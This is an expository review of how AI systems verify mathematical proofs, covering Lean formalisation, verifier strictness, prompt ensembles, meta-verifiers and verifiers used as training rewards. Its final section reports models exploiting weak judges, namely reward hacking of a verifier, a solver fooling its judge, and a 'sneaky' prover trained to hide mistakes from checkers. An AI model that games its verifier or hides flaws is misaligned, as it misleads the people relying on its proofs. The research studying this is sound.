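In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's code with the papers it is based on. Some intermediate results applied only to the special curves that the proof needs, and others used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated was an error in the papers or the code.

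Anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the written proof, or to find out whether the AI system that wrote it reasons carefully, needs to know what the translator changed. The written proof can be ignored only if the goal is just to know that the theorem is true.

### Turning each step into a Lean problem

One way to keep the formal proof close to the written one is to translate a step at a time. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, did this with textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis. They chose analysis partly because its steps often depend on conditions that authors leave unstated, such as that a denominator isn't zero or that a series converges. Their procedure has four stages:

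1. A language model rewrites the solution in a structured form that keeps its assumptions, steps and goal. A screening stage rejects versions that add important conclusions with no basis in the original.
2. Software makes the notation precise and works out where each assumption applies, with some help from a language model.
3. For each step, a program produces an obligation, which consists of everything the solution has assumed or established so far and the statement that should follow.
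4. GPT-5.6 Sol translates the obligation into Lean. Other models compare it with the original solution, and people decide the cases that any of them question.

The result is 26,116 obligations, or between eight and nine per exercise. Xie and colleagues call each one a "proof gap", by which they mean a space for a formal proof, not necessarily something the textbook left out.

They then asked AI models to fill these spaces. The table shows results for a sample of 280 steps from different exercises, with up to eight attempts at each. The last column shows how often the same model could prove the whole exercise from its original assumptions.

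| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

Steps are easier partly because the model can use everything the solution has already established. A verifier benefits more from being able to trace a failure to a particular place in the solution.

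However, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, ProofGap has no faulty steps, so it can't show how often this kind of checking would detect a gap. It does show how often sound steps would look suspicious, because Lean has accepted a reference proof of every step. The best models failed to prove about 12% of the steps in the sample. If failures were independent and equally common throughout the exercises, about two-thirds of sound solutions of average length would have at least one step that the model couldn't prove.

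Checking steps in Lean can also let a gap through, because a model could ignore the student's premise that √n is increasing and prove directly that √n tends to infinity. To test the student's inference, someone would have to replace √n with an arbitrary increasing sequence, and then no proof would be possible.

### What a failed formalisation means

An earlier system, *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025), treats each sentence of a solution as a claim to verify. A language model translates the sentence into the formal language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. If Isabelle accepts the translation, the system adds the sentence to its list of established facts. If not, the user can try again, rewrite the sentence or put it on hold. The interface marks sentences on hold in yellow, so the user can see which parts of the argument are still unverified.

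Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on grade-school word problems with correct solutions. With up to ten attempts at each failed step, the better of two small models got every step accepted in only 27.9% of the solutions. In about half, it got none accepted. A reviewer who treated every failure as a gap would have wrongly flagged 72% of the solutions. Current models would do far better on problems this easy, but some of the difficulty came from how people write solutions. In a separate test on 100 number theory problems, small changes to the wording of the solutions raised the share that passed completely from 6% to 12%.

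Xie and colleagues explain that a formalisation can fail because the original argument may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the model may be unable to prove a statement that is true and correctly translated. They cite another benchmark, MA-ProofBench, in which experts had reviewed the Lean statements. Several models wrote many correct proofs in ordinary language for its problems but almost none in Lean, often because they cited library theorems that don't exist or left their proofs unfinished.

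Proving in Lean that the rule behind a step is false gives much stronger evidence, provided the author actually used that rule. If a model can prove neither the step nor its negation, the reviewer knows where to look but not whether anything is missing.

### Arguments that Lean can't yet check

In pure mathematics, the main obstacle is often that nobody has written the necessary definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib before anyone can begin a proof. Size is another obstacle. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

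Arguments that rely on pictures are harder to formalise. Xie and colleagues removed exercises that readers couldn't understand without figures, tables or geometric intuition. Someone could still formalise many of these by describing the picture in words, but the description might add or omit a premise.

Many arguments that people need to check have no agreed formal statement. Nobody can write a complete definition of a good clinical note, or of acceptable behavior in Park and colleagues' moral judgments. Even when someone can put an argument into Lean, Lean can't check whether its premises are true. Lean would reject the argument "the supplier passed its security audit, so our customers' data are safe" because it lacks a premise connecting the two claims. If the author added "every supplier that passes an audit keeps its customers' data safe", Lean would accept the argument, even if that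 premise were false.

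## How strict can a verifier be before it rejects sound work?

Unlike Lean, a verifier that reads ordinary prose has to accept some omissions. If it requires support for every step, it will find more gaps but also reject proofs that are merely concise.

Suppose a verifier gives each proof a suspicion score from 0 to 3 and rejects every proof whose score reaches some threshold. The table shows invented results for two verifiers, A and B, that each read 100 flawed and 100 sound proofs.

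| Threshold for rejection | A: flawed rejected | A: sound rejected | B: flawed rejected | B: sound rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 70 | 2 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 8 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 96 | 25 |

Lowering A's threshold raises its detection rate from 40% to 90%, but only because A rejects more proofs, both flawed and sound. B has better discrimination, the ability to tell flawed proofs from sound ones. It can also catch 90 flawed proofs, but it rejects only 8 sound ones while A rejects 50. When a new prompt or more training raises a verifier's detection rate, we need the false-alarm rate to know whether the verifier's threshold fell or its discrimination improved.

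Researchers often average the detection rate and the share of sound proofs accepted, and call the result balanced accuracy. Verifier A's balanced accuracy is 67.5%, 75% or 70%, depending on the threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can make a verifier look less capable than it is.

### What strict verifiers complain about

Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 of their valid university-level proofs. They attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness about things like conventional omissions and harmless notation. The three valid proofs that Sun's verifier couldn't verify had similar omissions. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

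Sometimes the strict verifier is right and the graders are wrong, as Huang and colleagues found when they reread GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms. When they did the same for other models, 8 of Gemini 3 Pro's 10 rejections pointed to a critical error or a leap that would be hard to repair, as did 9 of GPT-5's 20. Another 9 of GPT-5's rejections pointed to minor faults. Of the 20 objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 made no sense. The samples are small and the researchers were judging their own method, but the results suggest that strictness is more useful in a capable model. Some of GPT-5.5's 94 "over-strict" rejections may also have been correct, since Kong and colleagues had no separate category for mistakes by the experts.

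### Asking the same model in different ways

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on human-graded olympiad proofs. With ordinary prompts, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. But the smaller models were much less consistent. The share of proofs on which they gave the same verdict three times was up to 25 percentage points lower.

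The strictest ordinary prompt, adapted from Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline, required the verifier to report every justification gap. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many sound ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points. Its detection rate didn't fall, so the share of sound proofs it accepted must have dropped by more than 50 points. Such strictness does less harm in Huang and Yang's pipeline, where the proof's author can answer a complaint and try again.

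With a more open-ended prompt, the smaller models tended to accept flawed proofs, either by repeating the faulty reasoning or by inventing the missing argument themselves. Naik and colleagues wanted to know whether these models could find the errors if someone asked in the right way. They had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write and refine prompts until nearly every one of 140 flawed proofs had at least one prompt that led gpt-oss-120b to the right error. The resulting 12 prompts included these:

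- "Justification Gap Finder" looks for phrases such as "it is clear that" and "the argument extends", and asks whether each step would need more support in a competition.
- "Non-Sequitur Detector" checks whether the conclusion after each "therefore" or "hence" really follows.
- "Proof Repair" asks what would have to change to make the proof correct, and rejects the proof if the model can name specific changes.
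- "Extreme Skeptic" assumes that the proof is wrong and rejects it if there is any doubt about any step.

The student's line about √n contains none of the phrases that the Gap Finder treats as signs of a gap, but it does contain a "therefore". Proof Repair, like elaboration, uses the habit of filling gaps.

Together, the 12 prompts found the right error in all but three of the 140 proofs. Extreme Skeptic alone found it in only 108, so being suspicious was not enough. (Another model had identified the "right" errors from reference solutions and marking schemes, and the researchers checked 15 of them.)

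Individual prompts wrongly rejected up to 37% of sound proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any prompt objected would be far too strict. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that would also accept sound proofs. The final version runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. One prompt compares what the problem asks for with what the proof establishes, and another checks the conditions of every cited theorem. The final set excludes the Justification Gap Finder, and its new sceptical prompt tells the model to accept small gaps that are trivial to fill.

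On one dataset, the combination raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. On another dataset of 1,000 proofs, gpt-oss-120b with the combination accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones. GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of the flawed proofs but rejected more of the sound ones. The researchers used 200 of the 1,000 proofs to develop the prompts, so the gains on the other datasets are better evidence.

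The smaller models raised false alarms less often and also missed flaws less often, so they got better at telling sound work from flawed work. This improvement depended on asking separate questions. Merging the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt, and running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than using the varied set.

### Does training teach mathematics or a grading style?

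Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had already found that prompts matter a great deal. The table shows gpt-oss-120b's approximate rates on about 430 competition proofs with majority votes of five, derived from other accuracy measures in the paper.

| Instructions | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
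|---|---|---|
| Review each step and stop at the first error | 91% | 33% |
| Apply a competition standard that allows small slips | 92% | 21% |
| Huang and Yang's strict instructions | over 99% | 74% |
| Judge every step separately and reject if any fails | 99% | 64% |

The competition standard did better than the first prompt on both measures. Under this standard, the verifier should accept a skipped step that follows without much reasoning, but reject a proof that presents a nontrivial step as trivial. The two strictest methods caught nearly all the remaining flawed proofs, but rejected most of the sound ones.

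Voting was less useful. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of several runs often finds the real mistake, but the other runs can outvote it. Having the model choose the best of its own judgements helped somewhat. On a harder dataset, the share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 99% to 91%.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B as a verifier on about 3,000 AI-written proofs that people had marked correct or incorrect, using reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the human label. Training made the choice of prompt matter much less and greatly improved the model's results on graded proofs.

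To find out whether the model had learned to judge mathematics, they also tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with known numerical answers. Half the solutions had the right answer and half had a wrong one. The table shows the same model's results with the competition-standard prompt, before and after training. The rates are again calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | Before training | After training |
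|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 60% | 93% |
| Sound proofs rejected | 9% | 34% |
| Wrong-answer solutions rejected | 56% | 90% |
| Right-answer solutions rejected | 33% | 83% |

On the graded proofs, balanced accuracy rose only from about 76% to 80%, so most of the change came from a stricter threshold. On the other test, the model barely improved at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. Some of the solutions it rejected despite their right answers may have had faulty reasoning. But a solution with a wrong answer must contain a flaw, and such solutions still made up 37% of those the model accepted, down from 40% before training.

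Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mainly learned to adjust its threshold and to recognise incorrect styles of proof, such as those with missing justifications. Recognising missing justifications helps find gaps, but a model that has learned only the style of such proofs may accept a well-presented proof that lacks a premise and reject a terse but complete one.

A verifier could easily learn style from the human labels. The researchers wrote a rule that accepted a proof only if it wasn't about a triangle and contained a line of three dashes. The rule agreed with the labels 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because AI models often get geometry wrong and the OpenAI models that wrote more of the correct proofs used dashes to separate sections.

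Even a strong verifier can be unreliable when sound proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 check 48 attempts by gpt-oss-120b at two hard olympiad problems. It accepted seven, all with critical errors. Neither providing a reference solution nor taking a majority vote of five fixed this.

### Checking whether the reported flaws are real

A verifier that earns rewards only for correct verdicts can also give bad reasons. If a proof is flawed, the verifier gets full reward for rejecting it, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the work of a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek, addresses this with a second model called a meta-verifier. The training loop has five stages:

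1. Experts give each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it omits details or has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal error or critical gap.
2. A verifier learns to write a critique and a score. Its reward is higher the closer its score is to the experts' score.
3. Experts rate some of the critiques, and the meta-verifier learns from these ratings to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The training program then multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.
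4. A proof-writing model trains with the verifier's scores as its reward.
5. The new proofs are harder to check, so they become training data for a better verifier. The system runs many critiques of each proof and has the meta-verifier check the complaints. If enough complaints hold up, the proof gets the lowest score that they support. If none do, it gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out.

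This automatic labelling replaced human experts completely in the last two rounds. The team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

Adding the meta-verifier raised the average rating of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. This suggests the verifier learned to invent fewer faults, not to detect more flawed proofs. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the ratings, so some of the gain may reflect its biases rather than better critiques.

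A meta-verifier that checks only the reported faults can't detect a gap that the critique leaves out. If every critique assumes the same unproven premise, stage 5 will label the proof complete, and the next verifier will learn to accept that gap. This is an inference from how the loop works, and the team did not observe it.

The proof writer also has to grade its own work. The proof's score makes up 76% of its reward, and the accuracy and quality of its self-assessment make up the other 24%. Suppose it writes the student's line about √n and the verifier gives the proof 0.5 for the omitted detail. If the writer grades the proof as perfect, its reward is at most 0.50. If it reports the gap, it can get 0.62. If it adds the line about M² and correctly grades the proof as complete, it can get 1.

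The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. These results show that the loop can produce complete proofs, but they don't measure how many gaps the verifier catches. The verifier's standard also suits contests better than research, because a proof can't get full marks if it cites a result from a paper without proving it, and most research papers do this.

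Kong and colleagues built a later verifier of the same kind from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Their meta-verifier compares each critique with an expert's explanation of the proof's faults, so it can penalise a missed fault as well as an invented one. They tested the verifier on 94 new proofs after each addition to its training or use.

| Stage | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
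| Original model | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% |
| Reward for the right reasons too | 72.1% | 33.9% |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| About 1,200 repaired proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| Rejection if any of eight checks fails | 85.0% | 20.6% |

Training on more flawed proofs mostly made the verifier stricter. Its ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones improved most when Kong and colleagues added repaired proofs, which AI models had produced by correcting flawed proofs as the experts suggested. The repaired proofs were added to balance the data, but they may also have helped because a flawed proof and its repaired version differ mainly at the fault, which would help the verifier learn which omissions matter. The experiment didn't test this explanation. With only 94 proofs, differences of a few points could be due to chance.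 On the same proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones and 36.8% of the valid ones.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

A verifier's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used to train another model, because that model can learn to exploit them. If the verifier passes proofs that skip the hard step, the model gets no extra reward for learning to prove that step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a very simple case. A model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair. An answer with the first five pairs wrong and the last one right gets the same reward as a correct answer.

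In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solver learned to fool its judge, which is direct evidence that models exploit weak judges. Chen and colleagues found that training against faulty answer keys lowered a model's scores. But neither study measured whether models learn to leave steps out.

In an earlier experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) trained OpenAI models on grade-school mathematics and studied how the training affected people's ability to check solutions. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became hard for people to evaluate in a limited time. They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller verifier that learned to predict whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role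 and with solutions that had wrong answers in its "sneaky" role.

As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Rewarding a model for convincing a verifier can therefore teach it to write more clearly or to hide its mistakes better, depending on what else it is rewarded for. Here the rest of the reward depended on known answers, which aren't available for a new theorem and don't test the reasoning.

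The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions had the right answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original solver and 22.3% for a prover trained in the usual game. However, they used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. The rewriter also only had to keep the same final answer, so it could fill or hide a gap in the original reasoning.

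The most direct evidence about proofs comes from Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*. They trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, using marks from gpt-oss-20b as the reward, and gave the grader a marking scheme for each problem. In one example, a proof could earn four of its seven marks for showing that a sequence is bounded, and would lose those marks if it skipped that step. Grading against a scheme is a form of list-then-check, and it may make a lenient grader harder to exploit, although Qu and colleagues didn't compare training with and without the schemes.

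An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the finished model's proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the Gemini 3 Pro grader used for testing. The evaluator agreed with the grader on most problems but found it slightly generous at times. In one case, the grader gave a proof with an algebraic error and too many gaps a much higher score than the evaluator did. Training on a model's marks therefore doesn't always produce proofs that skip the hard parts, but the evidence here is one person's reading of a sample.

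A pedantic verifier creates the opposite incentive. Under DeepSeek's scoring rule, an omitted detail can halve a proof's score, while an unnecessary paragraph doesn't lower it. A model that is unsure whether a step needs explaining should therefore explain it. This would probably lead to padding, and long proofs are harder for verifiers to check, but this too is an inference from the rule.

The available measurements don't settle the question. When Qu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their base model, its outputs grew longer. But when they first trained it to imitate DeepSeek's proofs, its outputs became extremely long, and reinforcement learning then shortened them. These lengths include the model's reasoning as well as the finished proof. Kim and Lee's rewritten solutions generally became shorter as training went on. Petrov and colleagues measured padding in finished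 proofs by having a model shorten them without changing the argument. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, but they didn't study how training affected this.

Penalising length would discourage padding, but it could also encourage a model to leave out steps that a verifier needs. When Qu and colleagues used their evaluator to compare several models, Nomos-1 wrote the most concise proofs, and the mistakes hidden in them were harder to detect.
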